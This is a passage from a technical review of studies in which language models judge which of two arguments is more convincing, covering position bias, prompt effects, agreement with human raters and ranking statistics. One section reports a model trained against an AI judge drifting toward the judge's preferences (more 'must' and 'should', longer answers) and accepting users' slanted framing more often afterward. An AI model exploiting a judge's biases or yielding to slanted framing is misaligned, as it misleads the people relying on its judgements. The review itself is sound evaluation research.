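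Single examples, which are closer to what Chen and Eger used, gave weaker evidence of the same kind. Acceptance was 5 and 7 percentage points higher on the two question sets when the example was a "yes". That comparison rests on only two examples of each kind, and the model that wrote the answers also received the examples.

A yes-or-no check on short answers is a different task from choosing between two arguments, but if a similar effect exists in pairwise judgement, an example with a verdict of 2 could make a model more likely to choose the second text. An example with a verdict of 1 might not have an equally strong effect in favour of the first.

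### The order of the two texts

Such a pull could explain the reversal if the order of the texts changed between the anchor pair and the rewritten pairs. If E came first in the anchor pair but second in the rewritten ones, a pull towards 2 would favour N in the anchor pair and the E side afterwards, and each resulting change of verdict would count as a negative case. An example with a 1 would produce positive cases in the same way, so copying the example's verdict would look the same as a changed response to emotion. If E came first in all four pairs of an instance, a pull towards 2 would favour the N side in every pair, which by itself gives no reason for verdicts to move in one direction.

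Chen and Eger don't report which text the models saw first or whether the order varied. Their two sample questions from the human readers' forms give a hint about the order people saw, but not the order the models saw. In the question about stolen pets, the emotional text comes first. In the question about livestock exports, the first text contains the phrases "our collective conscience" and "heartfelt petitions" and reads like one of GPT-4o's rewrites with added emotion. If it is one, the N side came first.

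The order in which two arguments appear can greatly affect the verdicts of models of this age. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of replies from the forum ChangeMyView in which only one reply had earned a delta for changing someone's view. Four models had to choose the more persuasive reply and could not call a tie.

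| Model | Picked the successful reply when it came first | Picked it when it came second | Picked it in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 82% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31% | 85% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38% | 78% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35% | 84% | 60% |

Gemma 3 picked the second text in 85% of pairs when the successful reply came second and in 69% when it came first. These shares add up to 154%, so the model must have picked the second text in both orders for at least 54% of pairs. For the other three models, the minimum is between 41% and 51%. Random variation can't explain this, because Labruna and colleagues used settings that give the same answer to the same prompt every time. They abandoned direct comparison as unreliable and had the models score each reply separately.

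Later models have the same problem. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models as judges of legal disputes. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model.

A model that always picked the text shown first, whatever its content, shows how much order could affect Chen and Eger's rates. If E always came first, the model would never change its verdict, and its consistency rate would be 100%. If the order were random for every pair, it would pick the E side half the time, so half of its verdicts would stay the same, a quarter would be positive and a quarter negative. Those figures all fall within the ranges for the eleven models. The better models cannot have been that biased, since they agreed with people more often than such a model would. But a weaker position bias could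 have affected any of the rates, and nobody can subtract it without knowing the order.

### A comparison that would isolate the explanation

To measure the effect of explaining, a researcher would have to change one part of the prompt at a time, and seven versions would be enough.

| Version | Form of the answer | Example's verdict | Example's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Label only | No example | No example |
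| 2 | Label, then explanation | No example | No example |
| 3 | Explanation, then label | No example | No example |
| 4 | Label, then explanation | 1 | Statistics, fallacies |
| 5 | Label, then explanation | 2 | Statistics, fallacies |
| 6 | Label, then explanation | 1 | Agreement, empathy |
| 7 | Label, then explanation | 2 | Agreement, empathy |

Chen and Eger used versions 1, 5 and 6. Comparing versions 1 and 2 would show whether asking for an explanation matters when the model has to give its verdict first. Comparing versions 2 and 3 would show whether writing the reasons before deciding matters. Neither comparison needs an example answer, because prompts can describe the format in words.

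Versions 4 to 7 separate the example's verdict from its reasons. Let G be the positivity rate minus the negativity rate, with a number to mark the version of the prompt. Then

effect of the reasons = (G4 + G5)/2 − (G6 + G7)/2,

effect of the verdict = (G5 + G7)/2 − (G4 + G6)/2.

Suppose a model has a gap of −4 points in version 5 and +6 in version 6, a reversal like the one in GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the reasons caused the reversal, version 4 should also give −4 and version 7 should give +6. The effect of the reasons is then −10 points and that of the verdict is 0. If the verdict caused it, version 4 should give +6 and version 7 should give −4, so the effect of the reasons is 0 and that of the verdict is −10. The gaps in versions 5 and 6 are the same in both cases, so Chen and Eger's data cannot show which one caused the reversal.

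Every pair would have to appear in both orders, and the researcher would also have to repeat each prompt unchanged to measure wavering. With five runs, that makes

7 versions × 1,000 pairs × 2 orders × 5 runs = 70,000 answers per model,

compared with 15,000 in the original study. One example for each version would probably be too few. In the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, the acceptance rate on one question set ranged from 53% to 71% depending on which single example the prompt contained. Several wordings of each example would keep the quirks of one sentence from passing for an effect of its reasons. Later experiments, which a separate section covers, come closer to isolating the effect of explanations.

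### Agreement with people on single pairs

The rates so far show only how often a model changed its verdicts. Chen and Eger also compared each model's majority verdict with that of the human readers, pair by pair. They compared which argument won, or whether the two tied, and whether the effect of emotion was consistent, positive or negative. The table gives the macro F1 scores.

| Model | Which argument won, English | Which argument won, German | Effect of emotion, English | Effect of emotion, German |
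|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.486 | 0.443 | 0.411 | 0.447 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.417 | 0.372 | 0.415 | 0.392 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.416 | 0.350 | 0.392 | 0.394 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.398 | 0.357 | 0.398 | 0.410 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.390 | 0.338 | 0.382 | 0.381 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.368 | 0.350 | 0.376 | 0.387 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.367 | 0.288 | 0.407 | 0.360 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.322 | 0.281 | 0.320 | 0.367 |
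| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.308 | 0.284 | 0.342 | 0.344 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.304 | 0.319 | 0.346 | 0.373 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.286 | 0.274 | 0.309 | 0.343 |

GPT-4o did best on three of the four measures and was the only model above 0.4 on all of them, but its scores are still much closer to the one third expected from guessing than to a perfect 1. Chen and Eger give the range of scores as 0.32 to 0.49, although the lowest score in their table is 0.274. Larger models generally agreed better with people, but Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse than Qwen2.5-0.5B on which English argument won, and Mistral-7B came third on the effect of emotion in English, ahead of models many times its size.

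These scores somewhat overstate the models' performance, because Chen and Eger report only the result from each model's best prompt. When three prompts are tried on the same pairs, one can score highest partly by chance. The paper also leaves out which of the three brought a model closest to people, the most useful comparison for anyone writing a prompt.

The scores for the winning argument also mix two kinds of failure. A model that never calls a tie has an F1 of 0 for ties, so it needs an average F1 of 0.73 on the other two labels to reach a macro F1 of 0.486. That would make it quite good at picking winners. Another model could get the same macro F1 while picking winners less well, if it called ties as often as people do but on the wrong pairs. Separate scores for the three labels would distinguish these cases.

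Chen and Eger also don't report how well one reader's verdicts would have matched the majority verdict of the others, so there is no human score to compare with these. All five readers agreed on only about one pair in ten, so some of the gap between 0.486 and 1 must come from the human labels. The next section discusses how much agreement a model can reach when people disagree. Newer models still show a gap on related tasks. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of whether an argument would change someone's mind with whether it actually did, and found only slight agreement for every model it tested.

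### The same totals from different pairs

A model's rates can thus be similar to people's even when its verdicts differ from theirs on most pairs. In an invented example, ten cases each compare a rewritten pair with its anchor pair. Each case is marked C (consistent), P (positive) or N (negative).

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | C | C | C | C | C | C | P | P | N | N |
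| Model | C | C | P | P | N | N | C | C | C | C |

People and the model both have a consistency rate of 60%, a positivity rate of 20% and a negativity rate of 20%. Yet the model matches people only in cases 1 and 2, because emotion changed the human verdict in four cases and the model's verdict in four others. The model's F1 is 0.33 for consistent cases and 0 for the other two categories, so its macro F1 is 0.11.

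The example is deliberately extreme. A model that shuffled the same ten labels at random would match people in

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44% of cases

on average. Over many cases its macro F1 would be about one third, because its precision and recall for each label would both equal that label's share, and the three shares add up to 1. Its rates would still be exactly right. On the effect of emotion, the eleven real models scored between 0.309 and 0.447, so the weakest did no better than this shuffling and the strongest did moderately better.

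People and a model can match on the effect of emotion and still prefer different arguments. In case 1, people may have chosen E both before and after the rewriting, while the model chose N both times. The scores for the winning argument and for the effect of emotion therefore need separate columns.

Pooling the five sources hides differences in a similar way. The human lean towards emotion in the parliamentary speeches nearly cancels the lean against it in the German factual arguments. Chen and Eger give the models' rates only for all sources together, so a model that mildly favoured emotion everywhere, even in the factual arguments, would appear as close to human judgements as one whose preference changed direction where people's did.

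How much this matters depends on the use. A researcher measuring how often emotional rewriting helps across thousands of parliamentary speeches needs accurate totals, and could tolerate errors on single speeches if they cancelled out. Someone who asks a model to choose between two drafts of one speech needs that particular verdict to be right.

The same divide appears in surveys when language models replace human respondents. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models could reproduce the spread of answers in a group far better than individual members' answers. Matching an average is easier still and can be misleading. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), Moon, Kim and colleagues had models repeat a 2010 experiment on how Koreans buy instant noodles. The models captured differences in purchases between conditions reasonably well. But for the number of packs bought, none matched the spread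 of human answers as well as a simple baseline that used the overall human distribution for every condition.

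## Judging by logic, rhetoric and dialectic, and the limit set by human disagreement

Chen and Eger asked models which of two texts is more convincing, without defining what counts as convincing. Ocampo and colleagues asked three narrower questions: which argument is stronger logically, which is stronger rhetorically, and which is stronger dialectically, meaning that it does more to help settle the dispute. Wachsmuth and colleagues classify emotional appeal only under rhetoric, so a model that keeps the three standards apart should give a moving story credit for its rhetoric but not for its logic.

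The twelve models in the study have between 7 and 104 billion parameters and come from five families: Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Olmo 2 and Command-R. Anyone can download them. They date from late 2023 to early 2025, so they were already old when the study appeared in 2026.

The arguments and human verdicts come from Gienapp and colleagues' collection of 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. Ocampo and colleagues used 13,952 pairs, each with one human verdict per question. They list as a limitation that the original study had more than 41,000 comparisons. But three questions on 13,952 pairs make 41,856 verdicts, so this is almost certainly the same set counted differently.

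### Three ways of asking

With the bare prompt, the model judges which argument is "logically", "rhetorically" or "dialectically" stronger and can answer A, B or Tie. The prompt doesn't define the three adverbs.

A second version adds three solved examples from the same topic: one where the right answer is A, one where it is B, and one where it is a tie. For the first two, Ocampo and colleagues chose the pairs with the widest gap in human scores so that the examples would be clear-cut.

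The third version lists criteria, including five for rhetoric: which argument seems more trustworthy, makes a stronger emotional appeal, has the clearer style, has the more appropriate style, and is better arranged. Each comes with a definition. The definition of emotional appeal doesn't quite fit its question, because it describes success in winning the audience over rather than the strength of the appeal.

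Ocampo and colleagues call this third version "chain-of-thought", the usual name for a prompt that gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The prompt tells the model to think step by step but also to give only the label, and the software allowed only the three labels as output, so no model could write any steps. The results therefore show the effect of the list of criteria and provide little evidence about reasoning.

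Each model judged every pair three times under each prompt. The majority label counted, and a three-way split became a tie.

### From verdicts to a ranking

Ocampo and colleagues turned the verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model from the first section, in which an argument with merit a beats one with merit b with probability a / (a + b). The formula also gives probabilities for pairs that nobody judged. Suppose the first of three arguments beats the second in 75% of comparisons, and the second beats the third in 67%. Their merits are then in the ratio 6 to 2 to 1, so the first should beat the third in 6/(6 + 1) = 86%. Each argument in the collection appears in about 22 pairs per question and is never compared with most of the others on its topic, so the ranking depends on such inferences.

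This formula doesn't allow for ties, so Ocampo and colleagues counted each tie as two comparisons, one won by each argument. This brings the two arguments' merits closer together.

### The results beside the baselines

The table gives results for eight of the twelve models, averaged over the three questions. Rank correlation compares the model's ranking with the human one. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the model and the human worker gave the same label.

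| Model | Rank correlation, bare prompt | With examples | With criteria | Agreement, bare prompt | With examples | With criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 0.441 | 0.477 | 0.465 | 52.3% | 52.9% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.466 | 0.459 | 0.443 | 50.8% | 49.0% | 49.6% |
| Command-R-104B | 0.362 | 0.381 | 0.357 | 47.1% | 45.6% | 47.4% |
| Olmo2-32B | 0.377 | 0.295 | 0.380 | 42.4% | 44.3% | 45.3% |
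| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.326 | 0.359 | 0.201 | 47.5% | 49.6% | 44.9% |
| Llama-8B | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.056 | 42.7% | 46.6% | 37.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.232 | 0.082 | 0.213 | 26.9% | 39.5% | 22.4% |
| Mistral-22B | −0.094 | −0.053 | −0.084 | 42.9% | 42.7% | 42.1% |

Llama-70B with examples did best on both measures, but adding examples or criteria to the bare prompt did not reliably help. Examples improved the rank correlation for six of the twelve models and lowered it for the other six. The criteria lowered it for eight. Because the rhetoric prompt introduced all five criteria at once, the results don't show what the question about emotional appeal contributed.

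The best of 36 combinations of model and prompt agrees with people on 52.9% of pairs when choosing among three labels. That is about six percentage points better than always answering "A", the most common human label, which agrees with people on 46 to 48% of pairs, depending on the question. All the agreement figures may be a few points too high, because people chose A in only 42 to 45% of pairs, and a judge that always answers A should agree with them exactly that often.

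Ties account for some of the poor results. On rhetoric, people called 17.6% of pairs a tie, while Llama-70B with examples called only 0.6% a tie, so nearly every human tie counts as an error. If the reported agreement is right, the model chose the same winner as the worker in about 64% of the pairs where the worker chose one, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The models look better when judged by their rankings. Always answering "A" gives a rank correlation of 0.121, far below 0.477. But Ocampo and colleagues did not include argument length as a baseline. Length alone correlates with the human scores in this collection at 0.63 or more, so ranking arguments by word count would probably have matched the human ranking better than any of the twelve models did.

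The kappa of 0.493 that Ocampo and colleagues report for Llama-70B, quoted in the first section, looks much too high. Kappa is supposed to be about 0 for a judge that answers at random, but their random baseline gets 0.286. It should be exactly 0 for a judge that always gives the same label, and theirs gets 0.41 to 0.44. The ordinary formula gives a different figure. On logic, people answered A, B and Tie in 44.6%, 41.0% and 14.4% of pairs, and Llama-70B did so in 64.7%, 31.4% and 3.8%. The chance of agreeing by accident is

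0.446 × 0.647 + 0.410 × 0.314 + 0.144 × 0.038 = 0.42.

With an observed agreement of 0.53, kappa is (0.53 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.19. The other two questions give nearly the same result. All three values indicate slight agreement, well below the "moderate" level that Ocampo and colleagues describe.

### When agreement and ranking point in opposite directions

Mistral-22B agreed with people on about 43% of pairs, which was mid-range among the models, but its ranking was slightly worse than random. Under the bare prompt, it answered "B" for about 90% of pairs. People chose B for about 41%, so the model reached that agreement rate without distinguishing good arguments from bad ones.

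Mistral-7B shows the reverse. Under the bare prompt it called 81% of the logic pairs a tie, which made its agreement very low, but the few winners it named still gave a rank correlation of 0.232. With three examples in the prompt, it almost stopped calling ties on logic and rhetoric, though it still called 63% of the dialectic pairs a tie. It chose B in 95% of logic pairs and A in 85% of rhetoric pairs. Its agreement rose by 13 points, but its ranking became much less informative. Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model from the same company, went from choosing B in 75% of rhetoric pairs to choosing A in 95% once it saw examples. Examples can evidently create or reverse a position bias, even when they include one answer of each kind.

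Ocampo and colleagues also report that the models were stable, with at most 7.75% of pairs getting different labels over the three runs, but that figure counts only pairs that got a different label in each run. For the least stable combination, Mistral-22B with examples, another 57% of pairs got two different labels, so only 35% got the same label every time.

At the other extreme, most of the small models labelled each of the 13,952 pairs the same way in all three runs. This is surprising because Ocampo and colleagues used a setting that makes answers partly random, so a model that was even slightly uncertain should have changed a few labels. The runs may have shared a random seed, which would make the second and third runs repeats of the first.

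### One impression or three judgements

Llama-70B with examples scored almost the same on all three questions. Its agreement was 53.0% for logic, 52.8% for rhetoric and 53.0% for dialectic, and its rank correlations were between 0.464 and 0.488. Ocampo and colleagues conclude that the three qualities are about equally hard to judge. But the model would also get similar scores if it formed one general impression of each pair and used it to answer all three questions, as long as human verdicts on the three qualities tend to be correlated. They probably are, since logical and rhetorical quality were closely correlated in Wachsmuth and colleagues' scores.

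Under the bare prompt, which differs by only one word between the three questions, the model chose B in 37% of pairs for logic, 44% for rhetoric and 31% for dialectic. At least 7% of pairs must therefore have received a different label for rhetoric than for logic. So the word "rhetorically" affected the model's choices, though not necessarily in the right way. A better test, which Ocampo and colleagues don't report, would take the pairs in which workers preferred one argument for its logic and the other for its rhetoric, and check whether the model's preference changed too. Each verdict came from a single worker, so some of those pairs would reflect only a careless answer, and the test would need more votes per verdict.

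A newer study, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), suggests that the separation is weak. Two sizes of Gemma 4, an open model that Google released in 2026, compared 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments and gave separate verdicts on logic, rhetoric, dialectic and overall quality. When a model picked an overall winner, it preferred the other argument on one of the three qualities in at most 1.2% of pairs. Most mismatches between the overall verdict and the other three involved a tie or a verdict that changed with the order of the arguments.

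The smaller model's overall verdict matched its verdict on rhetoric most often (94%) and on logic least often (82%). The order was reversed for the larger model, with 99% for logic and 89% for rhetoric. Each model wrote all four verdicts in one answer, which may have made them more alike. Still, the better-reasoned argument is probably the less effective one in more than the 1% of pairs where the larger model's overall verdict differed from its verdict on logic.

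### How much agreement is possible

Even a perfect judge couldn't agree with every worker, because workers disagree with each other. Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement in *STATe-of-Thoughts*. They built a system that plans an argument step by step, choosing a structure and subtopic for each step, and used language models to judge the results. To validate one of these judges, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini from 2025, they recruited 288 people. Each person had to pick one argument from each of 10 pairs, drawn from a pool of 50 pairs, which gave about 58 verdicts per pair. All the arguments supported a ban on single-use plastics.

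Two people who judged the same pair agreed 56.0% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.118. GPT-5-mini matched the majority verdict on 72.0% of pairs.

It is tempting to read 72 against 56 and conclude that the model is much better than a person. But a majority of 58 people is a steadier target than one person, so the two figures measure different things. Suppose that in every pair a share p of people prefers the favourite. Two people picked at random then agree with probability

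p² + (1 − p)².

For this to equal 0.56, p must be about 0.67. One person therefore agrees with the majority about 67% of the time, and that is the figure to put beside the model's 72%. The comparison can also run the other way. A model that sides with the majority on 72% of such pairs agrees with a single random person in

0.72 × 0.67 + 0.28 × 0.33 = 57% of cases,

against 56% for two people. On this reckoning GPT-5-mini did about as well as a typical participant, perhaps slightly better.

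Bamberger and colleagues also made a fairer comparison. They left out one participant at a time and checked whether that person or the model agreed more closely with the rest. The model did at least as well as the person 84.1% of the time. This is good evidence for one judge on one topic, but the 72% figure is 36 of only 50 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be between 58% and 83%. The same system also wrote every argument, so many pairs may have been close to equal in quality, which would explain why people agreed so little.

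The same calculation gives a ceiling for the results of Ocampo and colleagues. If p is 0.67, a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would match a single worker on 67% of pairs. If p varies from pair to pair, the ceiling is even lower. In the data of Toledo and colleagues, chance-corrected agreement on pairs was 0.42, which means that two people agreed about 71% of the time and the ceiling is near 82%. Toledo and colleagues chose pairs with a likely winner, so their figure is probably too high for ordinary pairs. Llama-70B's 64% on rhetoric, excluding ties, might therefore be close to the ceiling or well below it.

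Human disagreement is a weaker explanation for its ranking, which had a correlation below 0.5 with the human ranking. Each argument's place in the human ranking rests on about 22 verdicts, so individual quirks partly cancel out. Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, meanwhile, produced rankings that correlated with each other at about 0.82. Noise in the human labels could explain some of the gap between the two correlations, but the models could also share preferences that people don't have.

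### Close calls and clear winners

A single percentage doesn't show how much the result depends on which pairs are chosen. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues sorted their 15,000 pairs by how strongly people preferred the winner, measured as the gap between the two arguments' shares of positive ratings. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and its verdict counted only if it chose the same argument both times.

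| Result | Smaller Gemma 4 | Larger Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the human favourite, gap of 0.25 or less | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| Chose the human favourite, gap above 0.75 | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Chose the human favourite, all pairs with a verdict | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| Pairs without a stable verdict | 33.5% | 10.7% |

Both models were nearly always right when one argument was the clear winner, but did little better than chance on close calls. A researcher could report an accuracy of 57% or 95% for the same judge by choosing different pairs.

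The larger model has about 31 billion parameters and the smaller one 8 billion, of which the developers count 4.5 billion as effective. The two were similarly accurate where both gave a stable verdict, but the larger model gave one much more often. If unstable verdicts count as failures, the smaller model was right on 52% of all pairs and the larger on 72%.

The larger model also scored the 304 arguments of Wachsmuth and colleagues much as another expert might. On all fifteen dimensions, its agreement with each of the three experts was within or above the range of their agreement with one another. This includes emotional appeal, but the experts agreed so little on that dimension that the standard was easy to meet.

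### Debate speeches with fifteen raters each

Researchers can average many people's verdicts if one person's is a poor target. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 opening speeches for debates on 76 topics, averaging 614 words. Human experts gave 152, and the rest came from six automated methods, including IBM's Project Debater, a system built to debate against people. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. The study doesn't test pairwise judgement, because each speech was scored on its own, but it shows what can be learned from having many raters per text.

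Any two human raters agreed at a kappa of only 0.24. When Sternlicht and colleagues replaced one rater in each pair with a language model, some of the 23 models agreed with the remaining rater as closely as the replaced person had, and Qwen2.5-72B agreed more closely.

Beating a person in this way is easier than it sounds. If one treats kappa, roughly, as a correlation r between two raters, then the average of k raters has a reliability of

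k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.24 and k = 15 this gives 0.83, so the average ratings are fairly stable even though individual ratings aren't. A judge that predicted exactly how people would rate a speech on average would correlate with a single rater at √0.24 = 0.49, about twice the correlation between two raters. A model whose ratings have no individual quirks can therefore agree with people more than they agree with each other and still fall far short of the 0.49 maximum.

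OpenAI's GPT-4.1 best matched the averages of all fifteen raters, with a rank agreement of 0.66, where 1 means identical order. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, reached only 0.53. Asking for a sentence or two of justification before the score helped most of the larger models slightly. It hurt some of the smaller ones, partly because their answers no longer followed the required format.

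Models that ranked the speeches much as people did still scored them differently. Qwen2.5-72B gave the human experts' speeches an average of about 4, as people did. But it gave speeches written by GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong judges exaggerate the difference between good and bad speeches. Averaging ratings from fifteen people may also make the human scores less extreme. A model can therefore be useful for choosing the better of two speeches even when its scores are poor estimates of human ratings.

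Five of the better judges also preferred speeches by GPT-4.1 to those of the human experts. Nobody collected human ratings of GPT-4.1's speeches, so this doesn't show that an audience would agree. The experts' speeches were transcripts of live talk, whereas GPT-4.1 wrote tidy paragraphs with an introduction, three arguments and a summary, and language models often favour texts for their style.

The claim that models match people at this kind of task goes back at least to *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), which extended a collection of online debates that included votes and the voters' personal traits. Models had to tell strong arguments from weak ones, predict people's stances from their beliefs and demographics, and predict whether an argument would appeal to a particular person. The models did about as well as people, and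 combining the predictions of several models did better than people.

Combining judges helped less in the debate study. When Sternlicht and colleagues pooled the scores of three weak models, the result was 0.45, compared with 0.40 for the best of the three alone. Fifteen strong models together got 0.66, the same as GPT-4.1 alone. Pooling removes only errors that the models don't share.

### A rubric of fifteen criteria, and what training on it changed

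De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues wanted to improve a model's moral judgement by rewarding it for good arguments, so they needed a judge to assign the rewards. Their rubric turns all fifteen dimensions of Wachsmuth and colleagues' taxonomy into questions. On emotion, the judge must assess whether an argument makes a "successful emotional appeal", which fits the definition better than the "stronger" appeal in Ocampo and colleagues' prompt. Another question is whether the language and tone are proportional to the issue, so emotion can help an argument but too much can count against it. The judge reasons through all fifteen dimensions in writing before giving its four verdicts.

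The training material was 156 moral dilemmas from four novels, among them *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. The smaller Gemma 4 model argued each dilemma from five ethical standpoints, such as a utilitarian one, and wrote eight answers each time. The same model then judged every pair of answers in both orders, which makes 28 × 2 = 56 comparisons. If the winner changed with the order, the result was a tie. To allow for ties, the researchers used an extension of the Bradley–Terry model with an extra number ν, which is greater than 1:

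P(A beats B) = a / (a + ν × b).

When two answers have equal merits and ν = 1.5, each wins 40% of the time and they tie 20% of the time. Only the verdict on overall quality counted towards the reward.

The judge gave higher rewards to answers with more words such as "must" and "should", and the model used more of them over the course of training. The model also used "because" to explain and "though" to concede less often. Under the rubric, the judge was supposed to ignore length, but it still favoured longer answers, so the researchers had to subtract a separate penalty for length. The longer answers may sometimes have been better.

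They tested the model on other moral questions before and after training. Consistency here means giving the same verdict when the options are swapped. Validity means that a user's slanted premises don't change the judgement, and that the judgement matches the accepted moral of a fable.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
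| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became twice as consistent, but its judgement did not improve. It was no better at resisting the narrator, accepted a user's framing somewhat more often, and did slightly worse on the fables. The model scored its own answers on the framing test, and the figures depend heavily on which model does the scoring. When the larger Gemma 4 scored the same answers, the share that accepted the framing also rose, from 54.3% before training to 58.6% after.

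De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also made verdicts more consistent without any training. Putting four randomly chosen examples in the prompt cut the share of verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that changed with the order from 14.3% to 4.3%. On everyday advice questions, however, random examples raised the model's acceptance of the user's framing from 5.2% to 81.4%, by the model's own count. A researcher who checked only whether verdicts stayed the same when the order changed would have preferred the prompt with the examples.

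The model's consistency in giving moral advice also did not carry over to judging arguments. After training, reversing the order of two human-written arguments changed its verdict in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%. On the pairs where it gave a stable verdict both before and after training, it still chose the argument people preferred about 82% of the time.

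## What asking for an explanation does to the verdict

When Chen and Eger asked models for an explanation, their example answers put the label first and the reasons second. They could instead have asked for the reasons first, or used a model that reasons in hidden text before answering. A model writes its answer in order, so the reasons it writes can influence the label only if they come before it.

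### Reasons before, after or out of sight

If the model writes its reasons before its verdict, the verdict depends on them. Writing them may reveal a gap in an argument that the model would otherwise have missed. The model may also happen to begin by praising one argument, and then choose that argument because of the praise it has already written.

If a model gives its verdict before its reasons, the request for reasons can still affect the verdict, but the reasons themselves cannot. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that the explanation then depends on the verdict. A model that has written "A" goes on to explain why A is better, even if it was almost as likely to write "B".

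Models occasionally reverse their verdict while explaining it. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) told small open models to compare two answers and reply with a single character, but the models often wrote more. Three of the four models checked for reversals began with one letter but ended up choosing the other in 2.8% to 5.5% of pairs. Software that reads only the first letter would record the wrong verdict in those cases.

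Forcing an immediate verdict can also increase position bias. Villuri and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models on JudgeBench, a set of mostly technical questions with two answers each. For 12% to 49% of pairs, the models would have begun with something other than a verdict. When the researchers took the more probable verdict letter anyway, swapping the answers changed the winner in 90% of such cases, compared with 48% when the models could write before judging. The forced verdict nearly always went to the answer shown first. The software that Ocampo and colleagues used also forced an immediate label, which may have contributed to the position bias in their results, although several of their models favoured the second argument.

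Many newer models reason out of sight before they answer. Such a model still reasons when asked for only a label, and a verdict at the top of its visible answer still comes after that reasoning. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), swapping the order of the two answers changed 9.7% of JudgeBench verdicts when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 judged without reasoning, and 1.4% to 2.6% for judges that reasoned. But JudgeBench's technical questions have right answers that a model can work out, so reasoning may help less when a model chooses between two arguments.

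### How nine models defended their choices

Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, studied the reasons models give for preferring one argument to another. They used nine models, all from 2023: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, five versions of Meta's Llama 2 and two of Vicuna, an open model. The comparison of models is now mainly of historical interest, but the study's method and its findings about persuasive reasons are still useful.

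The models judged 400 pairs from the collection of Toledo and colleagues and 1,534 pairs that Elaraby and colleagues built from another IBM collection. Both arguments in a pair took the same side and had similar lengths. The models had to give a decision first and then "convincing reasoning". The prompt included one format example for each possible winner, to avoid favouring either verdict.

Elaraby and colleagues then kept only the pairs for which all nine models had picked the same winner as the human annotators, which left 30 of the 400 and 144 of the 1,534. This made the comparison of reasons fair, because every reason for a given pair supported the same choice. But the study can't show whether explaining changes the choice, because no model judged the pairs without explaining and the filter removed every pair on which the models differed.

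Crowdworkers rated the 270 reasons given for the 30 argument pairs. They first rejected reasons that were incoherent or only repeated the argument. Reasons from the two Llama 2 models not trained to follow instructions failed this check so consistently that those models were excluded. Workers then judged whether each remaining reason pointed out weaknesses in the losing argument (contrast) and whether it added anything new (novelty). Finally, they compared reasons for the same choice two at a time. In each comparison, three workers judged which reason was more persuasive or rated the two as equal. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.56.

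The largest Llama 2 model gave the most persuasive reasons, followed by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. This ranking rests on only 204 comparisons, about ten for each pair of models. The printed scores are also inconsistent, because Llama's average rank is 7.00, supposedly the highest possible, but its ranks are reported to vary, which is impossible if none could exceed 7. The order is more believable than the exact scores, since Llama also came first when GPT-4 rated the reasons for all 174 pairs.

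Contrasting the two arguments did the most to make a reason persuasive. In one pair of arguments against compulsory flu vaccination, the first was based on bodily autonomy and the second on the claim that force would breed distrust of medicine. One reason given for choosing the first was that the second was valid but less persuasive than an ethical principle. Longer reasons were also more persuasive. Among reasons of similar length, contrast was still significantly more common in the persuasive group, but novelty was not.

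A prompt can make a model argue this way. Elaraby and colleagues told a small Llama 2 model to write two sentences supporting its choice and two against the alternative. Its average rank, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 4.31 to 6.65 out of 9.

Elaraby and colleagues found no significant correlation in the unfiltered pairs between how persuasive a model's reasons were and how often it picked the argument humans had chosen. They tested so few models that they could have detected only a strong correlation. But on the larger set, both GPT models agreed with the human choice less often than the Vicuna models did and gave more persuasive reasons. Someone who trusts a verdict because the explanation is good may be responding to a well-placed criticism of the losing argument.

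### Whether explaining makes verdicts better

Later studies did compare verdicts with and without explanations, though on chatbot answers and conversations instead of arguments. Wang and colleagues had four models predict which of two answers people preferred, with and without first writing a brief explanation. The table shows their accuracy on two standard collections, with a tie counting as half right.

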